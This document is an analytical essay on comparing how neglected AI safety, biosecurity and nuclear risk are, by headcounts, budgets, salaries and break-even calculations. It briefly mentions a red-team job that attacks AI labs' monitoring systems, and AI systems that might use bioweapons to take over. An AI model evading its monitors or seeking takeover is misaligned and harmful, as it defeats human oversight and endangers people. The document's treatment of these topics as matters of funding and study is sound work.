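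McAleese was inconsistent about counting support work. He called everyone who worked on AI safety a "researcher", but removed two organisations, which had accounted for 15 people, from the 2022 list because they didn't seem to have any full-time researchers. The 2025 technical list includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a training programme. The non-technical list includes 15 at Coefficient Giving, under its old name, although a funder's employees mostly decide which research to pay for.

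Whether to count people in complementary roles depends on the question. A donor who wants to know how much effort goes into AI safety should include them, because the research would slow down without them. But a student deciding whether the field needs another interpretability researcher should leave them out. Both can use the 80,000 Hours estimate for 2022, which kept complementary roles separate.

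### Drawing a boundary around a budget

Counting money raises the same problem, and each rule for counting people has an equivalent. An analyst can count everything a listed organisation spends, as Manifund did with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives some of its money to other causes. The $42 million estimate for catastrophic biological risk was based on who the funders were, which is close to counting people by self-description. Lewis's $1 billion estimate for the same risk weighted each programme by how much it helped, much as an FTE count weights each person by the time they spend on the risk.

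In biosecurity, broadening the definition of the field increases spending by a larger factor than headcount. If American federal bodies with a role in biodefence employ 20,000 to 50,000 people, that is 125 to 310 times the narrow headcount, while their spending is over 400 times the targeted philanthropy. Governments buy vaccines and equipment as well as labour, and a purchase can add a billion dollars to the broad total while adding very few people. The comparison is rough because the narrow figures aren't limited to the United States.

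Spending is usually easier to measure than researchers' time, because organisations keep accounts of what projects cost, while few researchers record how many hours they spend on safety. But accounts don't show how to divide the cost of a shared purchase, such as a stock of respirators, between preparing for ordinary pandemics and preparing for catastrophic ones.

Safety work can also be measured by the share of computing power it uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Developers can log computing time more precisely than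 researchers' time, but people still have to decide which experiments are safety work. That week may also have been unusual, since a single large experiment could change the share.

Even careful official statistics include some staff in spending but not in headcounts. Eurostat (2026) explains that R&D headcounts should leave out canteen, maintenance, security and general administrative staff, while R&D spending includes their wages. If a laboratory has 80 researchers and technicians and 20 people in general services, its R&D headcount is 80 but its budget pays for 100 people. Dividing the budget by 80 therefore adds a quarter of the cost of a general services worker to the cost of each researcher or technician.

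## What does a full-time worker cost, and can a budget be converted into people?

Dividing a budget by the cost of one worker doesn't give a reliable headcount, because that cost varies widely and many budgets go mostly to things other than people. A worker costs about $200,000 a year at a British government institute and about $3 million at OpenAI's London office.

### Advertised salaries

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a San Francisco job running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful AI models, had a salary of $350,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, a similar job, pays $295,000 to $500,000. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) pays $174,000 to $253,000 with a target bonus of 15%, but calls for only three years' experience. The company's much more senior *Senior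 Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* pays $262,000 to $365,000 with a target bonus of 25%. All three companies also give staff shares.

A single advertisement is only a rough guide to pay. Another copy of the Anthropic advertisement lists $315,000 to $340,000, and an older one, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, lists $280,000 to $600,000. Some people earn more than the top of the current range. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* cites American visa filings showing that Anthropic paid 14 technical staff base salaries of $300,000 to $690,000, and OpenAI paid 29 people $200,000 to $530,000. Those filings predate Meta's hiring spree, which pushed up pay across the industry in 2025.

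Salaries at nonprofit research groups differ from one another almost as much as they differ from salaries at the companies. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do on their own, offers researchers $285,548 to $503,116 and is open to paying very experienced and exceptional ones much more. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* job pays $120,000 to $190,000 and asks for a PhD or several years of research experience. METR pays about two and a half times as much at the midpoints of the two ranges. Apollo Research's *AI Red Team Engineer*, who attacks the monitoring systems that AI labs use on their own models, earns a salary between the two, at $182,000 to $238,000 in San Francisco or £122,000 to £160,000 in London, plus equity. Apollo says it will raise salaries soon.

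Governments pay less than AI companies. According to the job listing *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, most offers at the UK's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $86,000 to $191,000 at October 2026 exchange rates. The top salary combines an ordinary civil service salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Even with the allowance, it is well below the £250,000 to £270,000 that Anthropic has advertised for a research job. The institute's post is for someone who studies AI models of biology and whether people could misuse them, so its pay scale is also evidence of what a biosecurity specialist costs.

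Experienced policy specialists in the US civil service usually hold grades 13 to 15. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), the federal pay scale for the Washington area, starts grade 13 at $121,785 and caps grade 15 at $197,200. Nuclear and biosecurity policy groups in Washington recruit many of the same people, so this range is a reasonable first guess at what their senior staff earn.

An American charity's annual tax return gives a firmer figure, because it lists both payroll and number of employees. The employee count includes everyone who worked there at any time in the year, so a charity with high turnover will seem to pay less per person than it does.

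### Shares, pensions and overheads

At the big AI companies, salary can be the smaller part of pay. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and total staff costs of £258 million. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* attributes £87 million of this to salaries and £168 million to shares, or about £790,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per employee.

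A safety researcher at OpenAI's London office may not earn the office's average of more than £2.3 million a year. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of reporting by the Guardian, notes that the office also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams, and that AI researchers get the highest pay. OpenAI also makes large share awards outside London. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025.

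A company spends no cash when it grants shares. Its existing shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. A nonprofit has no shares to give, so it has to compete with cash. METR's salaries are close to those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a researcher who chooses METR may still give up more than a million dollars a year.

When converting a budget into people, the budget and the cost per worker must either both include shares or both exclude them. Suppose OpenAI has 200 safety staff, as Olson's column reported, and each costs $600,000 in cash and $1.5 million in shares. The cash budget for them is $120 million. Dividing that by the full $2.1 million per worker gives about 57 people instead of 200.

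Salary also leaves out pensions, insurance, employer taxes, offices, managers and administrators. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to pensions, which comes to 14% to 18% of total pay. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR matches pension savings of up to 8% of salary and provides health insurance, relocation support and two catered meals a day. For these employers, one and a half times pay is a fair round figure for the full cost of a worker, though none of them publishes its own.

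### What $10 million a year buys

Each figure in the table is the midpoint of the advertised salary range plus 50%. Google DeepMind's figure also includes the target bonus. The figures exclude company shares and computing costs.

| Employer and job | Pay | Full cash cost per worker | Workers for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $425,000 | $640,000 | 16 |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $398,000 | $600,000 | 17 |
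| METR, researcher | $394,000 | $590,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer | $246,000 | $370,000 | 27 |
| Apollo Research, San Francisco | $210,000 | $315,000 | 32 |
| US federal government, grade 14 | $166,000 | $250,000 | 40 |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $155,000 | $230,000 | 43 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $139,000 | $210,000 | 48 |

If the extra costs were 30% of pay instead of 50%, each employer could afford about 15% more people. At 80%, it could afford about 17% fewer.

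Differences in seniority also affect the comparison. The AI Security Institute's salary range covers everyone from fairly junior staff to its most senior researchers. At its top salary, $10 million would pay for about 35 people instead of 48. METR's range probably starts at a more senior level. It asks for at least eight years' experience for a cloud engineer job with the same starting salary, $285,548, as its research job.

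Including shares makes a much bigger difference than either adjustment. With OpenAI's average share award added, $10 million pays for about five people. At the London office's average cost, it pays for three, even before overheads. The same money would pay for 48 people at the AI Security Institute, also in London.

### When pay rises but the field does not grow

The average pay package at OpenAI's British arm was £1.1 million in 2024, so it doubled in a year. If a lab's safety team gets a similar rise and hires nobody, its part of the field will appear to double when measured by spending but stay the same when measured by headcount.

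Share awards are large enough to affect totals for the whole field. If OpenAI's 200 safety staff received the company's average share award, their shares alone would be worth $300 million a year, more than half of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. If the share price then doubled, that could add another $300 million to the field on paper. By the 1/R rule, AI safety would look much less neglected, although the same people would be doing the same work.

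If a nonprofit has to match the labs' salaries, higher pay can reduce the number of people it employs. METR once advertised a research job at $158,000 to $365,000. The midpoint of its current range is about 50% higher, so a grant that used to pay for 15 researchers would now pay for 10. Increasing METR's budget by half over that period would only have kept the team the same size.

Growth in spending on people has two parts:

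growth in spending on people = growth in headcount × growth in full cost per worker

If the wage bill triples while the cost per worker rises by half, headcount has doubled. Statisticians adjust spending for inflation the same way, by dividing it by a price index. The right index for AI safety would track the pay of machine-learning researchers, which has risen much faster than consumer prices.

A rise in pay can still reflect greater skill. If METR's new range attracts people who get twice as much done as those it could hire before, 10 of them will do more than 15 of their predecessors. A dollar total would reflect at least some of this difference, but a headcount would not. Higher pay also helps keep experienced researchers from leaving, which prevents a loss but adds nobody to the field.

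Skill probably doesn't explain most of the recent rise. The average ability of OpenAI's London staff is unlikely to have doubled between 2024 and 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites an estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, roughly a ninth of the average at OpenAI's London office in 2025. The companies differ, but not because OpenAI's researchers are nine times as able. Competition between companies and the rising value of their shares are better explanations.

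High pay also reflects how much a company values someone, which may differ from how much that person reduces the risk. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role pays $380,000 to $500,000 and requires no previous experience in safety or alignment. The salary mainly pays for the ability to run experiments on the most advanced models. That skill matters a great deal for some safety research but hardly at all for negotiating an AI treaty, so the pay gap between a lab researcher and a policy analyst is weak evidence of which one the field needs more.

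The best evidence that higher pay has bought more skill would be a change in who gets hired. An example would be if METR's earlier recruits had come straight from university and its recent ones had turned down senior jobs at the labs. If the same kinds of people are taking the jobs, the higher salaries have only raised the cost of each hire.

### The conversion formula

Let D be a field's yearly budget, s its labour share and c its full cost per worker. The amount spent on people is sD, and dividing by the cost of each person gives the number of full-time equivalents:

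N = sD/c

With a budget of $10 million, a labour share of 50% and a full cost of $200,000, there are 25 workers.

The easiest mistake is to count overheads twice. If c includes a worker's share of the rent, the labour share s must include rent too. It should leave out only costs that don't come with employing someone, such as stockpiles, laboratory equipment and computing.

Errors in the two numbers also multiply. If the true cost per worker is twice the guess and the true labour share is half the guess, the formula will give four times the true number of people.

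An existing headcount can help check the guesses. Toma's database recorded about $47 million a year of private grants for nuclear issues. With a labour share of 90% and a full cost of $200,000 per person, this would support about 210 people. The Ploughshares Fund survey suggested that several hundred people outside government were working on nuclear policy at the end of 2021. A full cost of $100,000 would give about 420 people, which fits the survey better. But the survey's higher count could also arise because universities or other sources paid many respondents, or because some worked on nuclear policy only part-time.

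The formula also gives the labour share when the other numbers are known. McAleese's 2025 lists include about 860 FTEs outside governments and AI companies. At $300,000 each, a guess between the costs for FAR.AI and METR, they would cost about $260 million. Philanthropists gave $500 million to $570 million that year, so pay and overheads would account for roughly half. The other half included money for later years and for people the lists missed, so not all of it went on computing.

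In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's expected grants for 2026 exceed $625,000 per person in the narrow headcount, about three times the full cost of a researcher at the AI Security Institute. If those grants all covered one year and paid only for people in that headcount, labour would account for a third or less of the money.

### Why labour share varies

A policy institute spends nearly all of its money on staff and offices. It may also pay for conferences, travel and one or two outside studies, so a labour share of 90% is plausible. If its budget doubles, it can hire about twice as many analysts at the same salaries.

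A stockpile budget pays mostly for goods. Snyder-Beattie's proposal to buy 30 million reusable respirators would cost $150 million to $300 million. If ten people at $200,000 each managed the purchase for a year, their cost would be $2 million, or about 1% of the total. An analyst who treated a $150 million budget as all labour would convert it into about 750 biosecurity workers.

The respirator purchase also pays the wages of the manufacturer's factory workers, though few people would call them biosecurity specialists. The labour share depends on whether the analyst counts such suppliers.

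The NNSA's own payroll covers only a small part of the labour it funds. The agency, its laboratories and its plants employ about 62,000 people, and Congress gave it about $26.6 billion for weapons and nonproliferation in 2026. If each worker's full cost is $200,000, the workforce costs $12.4 billion, or 47% of that money, and the rest would go on construction, machinery and materials. About 2,000 of the 62,000 are federal employees and the others work for contractors, so an analyst who looked only at the agency's payroll would find a labour share of about 1.5%.

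AI labs spend heavily on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, enough to employ 40,000 people at $2 million each. By Olson's figures, the AI companies in that tally had only about 11,000 staff in total.

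Most of that computing is for training new models and serving customers, so it doesn't show what share of a safety team's budget goes to labour. But safety researchers also need to train and test large models, and even a small part of a lab's computing could cost more than the people using it. AI agents that do some of the research add to the cost. Independent groups have similar costs on a smaller scale. METR's cloud engineer, for example, has to maintain systems that run many thousands of programs at once on rented computers.

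At OpenAI's British subsidiary, by contrast, staff account for about 95% of costs. IT之家 reports that the subsidiary had revenue of £293 million in 2025 and made a profit of £20.3 million, which implies costs of about £273 million. Staff account for £258 million of that. The London office is one of the most computing-intensive research offices in Britain, but its accounts resemble a think tank's, presumably because the American parent pays for most of the computing its researchers use.

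Because labour shares differ so much, an analyst should convert each part of a field separately and then add up the people. Suppose a field spends $10 million on each of three things:

- A policy institute with a labour share of 90% and a cost of $200,000 per worker has 45 people.
- A stockpile with a labour share of 1% and the same cost per worker has half a person.
- A lab team with a labour share of 20% and a cost of $2 million per worker has one person.

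The field has about 46 people. If the analyst instead used the averages of the three labour shares (37%) and the three costs per worker ($800,000), the formula would give only 14 people for the same $30 million.

### Does nuclear risk have 20,000 workers?

80,000 Hours estimated the size of the nuclear field by dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000, which gives 20,000 people. It called the division crude. The calculation assumes that the whole $1 billion is spent on staff and that each person costs no more than their salary.

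A salary of $50,000 is also very low for this work in the United States. It falls in grade 5 of the federal pay scale for Washington, a level at which the government hires people straight from university. A grade 13 specialist earns at least $121,785 and costs over $180,000 with 50% added for other expenses. 80,000 Hours uses a rate of $100,000 per person in its scoring table for comparing problems, which would halve the estimate to 10,000.

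| Full cost per worker | All spending on people | Half on people | A quarter on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| $200,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| $250,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

For American government work, $200,000 per worker and a labour share of about half are both reasonable assumptions. Together they give 2,500 people, an eighth of the published figure.

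The best argument for a lower worldwide cost per worker is that Russia and China, where salaries are lower, may account for more than half of government spending on nuclear risk. Suppose they spend $6 billion of the $10 billion total and a worker there costs $50,000, while workers elsewhere cost $200,000. If half of all spending goes on people, the $6 billion would employ 60,000 and the remaining $4 billion would employ 10,000. Cutting the combined 70,000 by 90%, as 80,000 Hours does with the money, leaves 7,000. Nobody outside those governments knows their budgets well, so this estimate is no firmer than the original, but the answer could be well above 2,500.

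A larger problem is that the calculation starts from quality-adjusted spending, which is a tenth of what 80,000 Hours thinks governments actually spend. The adjustment lowers the spending figure without changing how many people are employed. If half of the full $10 billion went to labour, at $200,000 per worker, it would employ 25,000 people.

The published figure of 20,000 is close to a plausible estimate of the number of people governments pay to reduce nuclear risk, but only because two effects happen to nearly cancel. For that purpose, the markdown made the total ten times too small, while the low salary and the missing labour share together made it eight times too large.

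The discount also makes the answer ambiguous. It could mean that a tenth of the 25,000 people spend all their time on preventing a large war, in which case 2,500 is a count of actual people. Or it could mean that all 25,000 do work that is a tenth as useful as work aimed directly at the problem, in which case 2,500 is a measure of useful effort. 80,000 Hours did not say which it meant. On the same assumptions, a 50% discount would give 12,500 and a 99% discount would give 250.

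## Do headcounts and dollar totals rank the three fields differently?

Headcounts and dollar totals mostly rank the three fields the same way. AI safety is the largest whether one counts the people or the money aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe. In an older comparison, it looked smaller than biosecurity by dollars and larger by people, but that comparison used a narrow figure for AI and a much broader one for biology. The choice of measure may still affect how biosecurity and nuclear risk rank against each other.

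### The three fields in one table

The ranges in brackets are judgements based on how much the sources disagree. An empty cell means that nobody has published a figure for it.

| Field | Narrow headcount | Broad headcount | Narrow dollars a year | Broad dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1,100 (1,000–3,000); 2025, McAleese, with the upper end from Qureshi | | $1.85 billion ($1.4–1.85 billion); 2026 forecast, Manifund | |
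| Catastrophic biological risk | 160 (100–300); 2026, Coefficient Giving staff | 20,000–50,000, US federal bodies only; 2024, Leader's Edge | Over $100 million ($100–200 million); 2026, Coefficient Giving | $62–93 billion ($27–130 billion); 2024 Forum estimate, corrected |
| Nuclear risk | Several hundred outside government (100–500); 2021, Ploughshares Fund survey, with the lower end from 80,000 Hours | | $30–45 million ($30–50 million); 2022–2026, several estimates | $10 billion ($4–20 billion); 80,000 Hours |

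We read the estimate of "a few thousand" people in AI safety as 3,000. It sets the top of the narrow range because it covers people who focus on the major risks. A broad headcount would also include adjacent specialists, but nobody has counted them.

Broad spending on AI safety is almost as unclear. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. If governments still outspent philanthropists in 2025, the two together spent over $1 billion. That is a minimum, because it leaves out whatever AI companies spend on making their own products safe.

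The broad headcount for nuclear risk also can't show whether headcounts and dollar totals rank the fields differently, because 80,000 Hours derived its figure of 20,000 people from a dollar estimate.

For biosecurity, the upper end of the narrow dollar range leaves room for smaller funders and for any biosecurity grants from the OpenAI Foundation.

### Ranking the fields column by column

AI safety has the largest narrow headcount. Its low estimate of 1,000 is twice the high estimate for nuclear risk and more than three times the high estimate for biosecurity. The ranges for those two fields overlap so much that their order is unclear.

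In narrow dollars, AI safety is the largest field, biosecurity is second and nuclear risk is third. AI safety's lead doesn't depend on the 2026 forecast, since philanthropists already gave the field $500 million to $570 million in 2025. AI safety would almost keep its lead even if we counted only one funder's grants for technical work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 amount was at least three times all private money for nuclear risk and about as much as all the money aimed at catastrophic biological risk.

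Manifund's forecast total has stayed close to $1.8 billion during the year, although its figures for individual funders have changed. In an earlier 2026 edition of its bulletin, Manifund forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, compared with $200 million now, and less than half the current figure from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It is unclear whether the largest entry, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, is all for AI safety. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient Giving has described it as money for AI safety. If it includes Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, the AI total is about 5% too high.

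AI safety is larger than nuclear risk by both measures, but the gap is larger in dollars. In 2025 AI safety had 11 to 19 times as much private money as nuclear risk and, by McAleese's count, 2 to 11 times as many people. Under the 1/R rule, nuclear risk therefore looks more neglected to a donor than to someone choosing a job.

80,000 Hours judges nuclear risk to be "probably less neglected" than AI risk, even though its profile puts philanthropic spending at about $30 million for nuclear risk and at least $50 million for AI. The judgement must therefore rest on its marked-down guess of $1 billion for government spending. Private funding for AI safety has since passed $500 million, so the judgement now depends mostly on that guess.

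Biosecurity ranks above nuclear risk by broad dollar totals. American biodefence spending alone, at $27 billion in 2026, exceeds the high estimate for spending on nuclear risk worldwide. The order reverses, at least within the United States, if the $87 billion the country is spending on nuclear weapons counts as risk reduction.

Whether nuclear risk ranks above biosecurity depends, in headcounts as in dollars, on whether warhead builders are counted as part of the field. The 62,000 people in the American warhead workforce outnumber the 20,000 to 50,000 in federal biodefence, but the 5,000 or 6,000 of them who may work on nonproliferation are fewer than the biodefence workforce.

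### Why biosecurity used to look larger

The older comparison put AI safety at $300 million a year and biosecurity at $1 billion. By headcount, AI safety was larger, with 1,100 people to biosecurity's 160. The order reverses between dollars and people, but the figures also differ in date and in what they cover, so the change of measure may not fully explain the reversal.

The $300 million was a raw total for 2022, mostly of grants aimed at AI safety. The $1 billion was Lewis's quality-adjusted figure, most of it for general work of a kind that the AI total left out. Changing one thing at a time shows what made the difference:

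| Comparison | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI safety ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dollar figures | $300 million | $1 billion | 0.3 |
| Narrow boundary for both, still in dollars | $300 million | $42 million | 7 |
| Narrow boundary, people instead of dollars | 400 | Under 100 | Over 4 |
| Narrow boundary, people, latest figures | 1,100 | 160 | 7 |

Narrowing the boundary for biosecurity multiplies the ratio by more than 20 and reverses the order. Switching from dollars to people then reduces the ratio by less than a factor of two, and even that may overstate the effect of the unit, because the headcounts come from different years. Hilton's estimate of 400 is from January 2023, while the figure of under 100 is from 2025. If biosecurity had only 60 people in 2023, the ratio in people would have been almost 7, as it is in dollars.

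Nobody has counted the workers behind Lewis's $1 billion, but if half of it paid for staff at $200,000 each, there would be 2,500 of them. AI safety, with 400, would still have been the smaller field. So changing the boundary is enough to reverse the old order, but changing the unit from dollars to workers is not.

A single funder's accounts allow a cleaner comparison because the date and the rule for sorting grants are the same for both fields. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, a ratio of 12. The fund's priorities aren't typical, but this ratio is of the same order of magnitude as the ratios for narrow headcounts and narrow dollar totals.

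Newer figures make it unclear whether the old ranking by dollars still holds. Philanthropy for AI safety was well below $1 billion in 2025 and looks set to exceed it in 2026. But Lewis's figure is about six years old, and would now be about $1.6 billion if it had grown as fast as American biodefence spending. Some of this year's AI grants will also pay for work in later years.

No one has published a quality-adjusted total for AI safety in 2026. A 14% discount would reduce $1.85 billion to $1.6 billion. That is a mild discount for a field whose funding has roughly tripled in a year, and one of the Forum users who added up the 2022 grants thought it plausible that much of that money had gone to ineffective work.

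### Where the unit may matter

Biosecurity and nuclear risk are harder to rank. In the early 2020s, biosecurity had about $42 million a year in targeted private money and nuclear risk had about $47 million. But biosecurity probably had fewer than 100 full-time specialists, while the Ploughshares Fund survey suggests the nuclear policy community had perhaps 475 people outside government.

Since then, biosecurity has overtaken nuclear risk in funding, with over $100 million expected this year against $30 million to $45 million for nuclear risk, but it may well still have fewer people. A donor comparing budgets would then see nuclear risk as more neglected, while a job-seeker comparing headcounts would choose biosecurity.

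Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in whom each count includes. The biosecurity count includes only people who work full-time on preventing human extinction. The nuclear survey went to anyone in nuclear policy, including people who work on Iran's enrichment programme or on securing radioactive material. If a third of the 475 worked full-time on preventing a large nuclear war, that would be about 158 people, almost the same number as in biosecurity. Settling the order would require a nuclear headcount that uses the biosecurity rule.

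### Linch's break-even point

A larger field can still be more neglected relative to its importance. In June 2023, Rockwell asked Forum users, *What would it look like for AIS [AI safety] to no longer be neglected?* A user called Linch replied with a rough calculation of how much AI spending would make biosecurity an equally good choice.

Under the 1/R rule, one more unit of resources does equal good in both fields when

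AI resources = value ratio × biosecurity resources

where the value ratio is how many times more important and tractable AI work is. Linch took biosecurity spending as $1 billion, quality-adjusted, and tried a ratio of ten. The break-even point is then $10 billion a year. With a ratio of 100 it would be $100 billion. Linch knew of people who thought the ratio was higher still, but didn't find their arguments convincing.

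Linch also gave an earlier threshold. With a ratio of ten, a talented generalist with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should already choose biosecurity once AI spending reached $1 billion. This seems too early. When the two fields are the same size, a recruit to AI safety still does ten times as much good, so the generalist would have to be ten times as effective in biosecurity to match that. Someone with the right background could be, but that is much more than a moderate advantage.

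Linch thought AI safety might still be extremely neglected in absolute terms even at $10 billion a year, since the world spends tens of billions on climate risk and a similar amount or more on ice cream. Another user in Rockwell's thread set the bar at hundreds of billions of dollars from governments, with tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law alone. These answers differ so much because the users were answering different questions. Linch's break-even is the point at which the next person should be indifferent between two fields, and two fields can reach it while both still need far more people.

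This year's expected AI philanthropy is 14% to 19% of the $10 billion break-even point. It may grow a great deal when wealth from AI companies becomes available to donate. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models that future giving from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. It estimates $6.84 billion a year for AI safety strictly defined, which is still about a third short. The break-even point may also change, as Linch acknowledged, because the calculation treats biosecurity spending as fixed. If Lewis's figure has risen to $1.6 billion, the break-even point is $16 billion.

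### The break-even in people

The same calculation with people gives a break-even of 1,600, ten times the 160 in biosecurity. McAleese's count of 1,100 for AI safety is about two thirds of that, and "a few thousand" is well above it. The field is also growing, and if a quarter of the people finishing research fellowships in 2026 find jobs in it, McAleese's total would rise to between 1,600 and 1,725, so AI safety may be reaching break-even about now.

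AI safety seems to be less than halfway to its break-even size when measured in dollars, but roughly at that size when measured in people. Most of the difference comes from what counts as biosecurity spending. If only targeted spending counts, the biosecurity total is $100 million to $200 million, and the break-even for AI safety is ten times that, or $1 billion to $2 billion. Expected AI giving in 2026 falls within that range.

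The right break-even therefore depends on whether general biosecurity work leaves less for specialists to do. In the same thread, Carl Shulman argued that specialists in both fields pursue whole categories of work that no one else is trying, and that this work has its own diminishing returns, which favours the narrow count. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, doubted that one can round everyone else's contribution to zero.

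The value ratio should also change with the boundary. Doubling 160 specialists adds much less effort than doubling everything in Lewis's $1 billion, so it will probably solve less of the problem. Because biosecurity is then less tractable per doubling, a ratio of ten for the quality-adjusted comparison would be higher for the narrow one, pushing the break-even above 1,600.

The choice of ten as the ratio matters more than any error in the headcounts. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a set of short Forum posts, Ajeya (2025) put the existential risk from AI at roughly 20% to 30% and that from biology at 1% to 3%. Dividing the AI risk by the biology risk gives a ratio of about 7 to 30. The break-even is then about 1,070 to 4,800 people, a range that includes nearly every published estimate of the size of AI safety. Ajeya, who then worked at Coefficient Giving, concluded that some generalists should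 move from AI to biosecurity, partly because biosecurity offered more straightforward projects. If it does, the ratio should be lower than the risks alone suggest.

Readers who replied to the post gave reasons for both a higher and a lower ratio. David Thorstad saw little evidence that biology poses an existential risk, which would make the ratio much higher. Another reader objected that work on AI could also shape how good the future is, not just prevent extinction. Arguing for a lower ratio, Ajeya pointed out that the biological estimate probably excludes AI systems that use bioweapons to take over. Defences such as respirators would also help against those systems, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards AI.

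The break-even point also depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. On the flatter 1/R^0.375 curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, AI safety would need 464 times the resources of biosecurity, or about 74,000 people, to break even. That curve was for global health charities, not research, but even returns slightly flatter than logarithmic would leave AI safety's headcount well below break-even.

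The same calculation for biosecurity and nuclear risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 at about one in ten, and cites estimates of 1% to 3% from a forecasting tournament for a biological catastrophe of that size. If the two risks are equally tractable, nuclear risk would need 530 to 1,600 people to match biosecurity's 160 in proportion to the risk, and it probably has fewer. For existential catastrophe, however, 80,000 Hours puts the nuclear risk at about 0.01%, compared with Ajeya's 1% to 3% for biology. Nuclear risk would then need fewer than two people to match.

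## Which measure better predicts what one more person or dollar would add?

The break-even calculations measure a field's resources in either people or dollars, but most projects need both. A new researcher adds little without a budget, and a grant adds little without someone to run the project. Headcount is usually the better guide for someone offering their time, and a dollar total for someone offering money, but the amount of money per person is the best sign of whether a field lacks people or money.

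### A model with two inputs

Economists often describe production with the Cobb-Douglas function:

Q = L^a × K^(1−a)

Q is the useful work a field produces, L is the number of people in it, and K is its spending on things other than people, such as equipment and computing. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on people. If a is 0.5, 1% more people raises output by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more spending on other inputs. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020) uses the same two kinds of input to study how a movement should grow.

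Differentiating Q gives the value of a little more of each input:

- One more person adds a × Q/L.
- One more dollar of other inputs adds (1−a) × Q/K.

Dividing the first by the second shows that one more person is worth a/(1−a) × K/L dollars of other inputs. If a is 0.5, that is K/L, the amount the field already spends on other inputs per person.

The table compares two invented fields. Both have a = 0.5, a full cost of $200,000 per worker and the same output. K is measured in units of $10,000.

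| | Field with few people | Field with many people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other inputs | $100 million | $10 million |
| Total budget | $120 million | $210 million |
| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by one more person | 5 | 0.5 |
| Added by $1 million of equipment | 5 | 49 |
| Added by $1 million of hiring | 25 | 2.5 |

A job seeker who compared headcounts would correctly choose the field with 100 people, where a recruit adds ten times as much as in the larger field. A donor who compared total budgets would also choose the smaller field, even though $1 million adds more in the larger one. Spent on equipment in the larger field, the money adds 49, while its best use in the smaller field, hiring five people, adds 25.

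The smaller field could also spend its money better. Salaries take only $20 million of its $120 million, although the model gives people and other inputs equal weight. If it split the budget evenly, it would have 300 people and $60 million of other inputs, and its output would rise by 34%. In this model, a field gets the most from its budget when the share it spends on salaries equals a. Nobody has measured a for AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear risk, and published totals rarely separate salaries from other spending.

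The value of a recruit also depends on whether twice the output means twice the progress. If it does, money makes people more useful. Quadrupling the equipment in the smaller field would double its output, and the next person would add 10 instead of 5. But if progress grows with the logarithm of output, as the 1/R rule assumes, then

progress = k × [a × ln(L) + (1−a) × ln(K)]

One more person now adds ka/L, and one more dollar of other inputs adds k(1−a)/K. The first depends only on the number of people, L, and the second only on the dollars spent on other inputs, K, so the job seeker could ignore budgets, and the donor could ignore headcounts when buying equipment.

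### Where the model fails

Many posts are fixed in number, but the model assumes that anyone who wants to join a field can. The Biological Weapons Convention had about three full-time staff in 2020, and even an excellent applicant couldn't be added unless governments agreed to pay for another post. Someone hired into an existing post would add only the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's.

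The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that people and other inputs can replace each other fairly easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is always 1 in this function. With that elasticity, if one field has ten times as much equipment per person as another, its next recruit is worth ten times as much equipment as the other field's. With an elasticity of one half, the recruit would be worth a hundred times as much. With an elasticity of zero, each person can use only a fixed amount of equipment, and any more sits idle.

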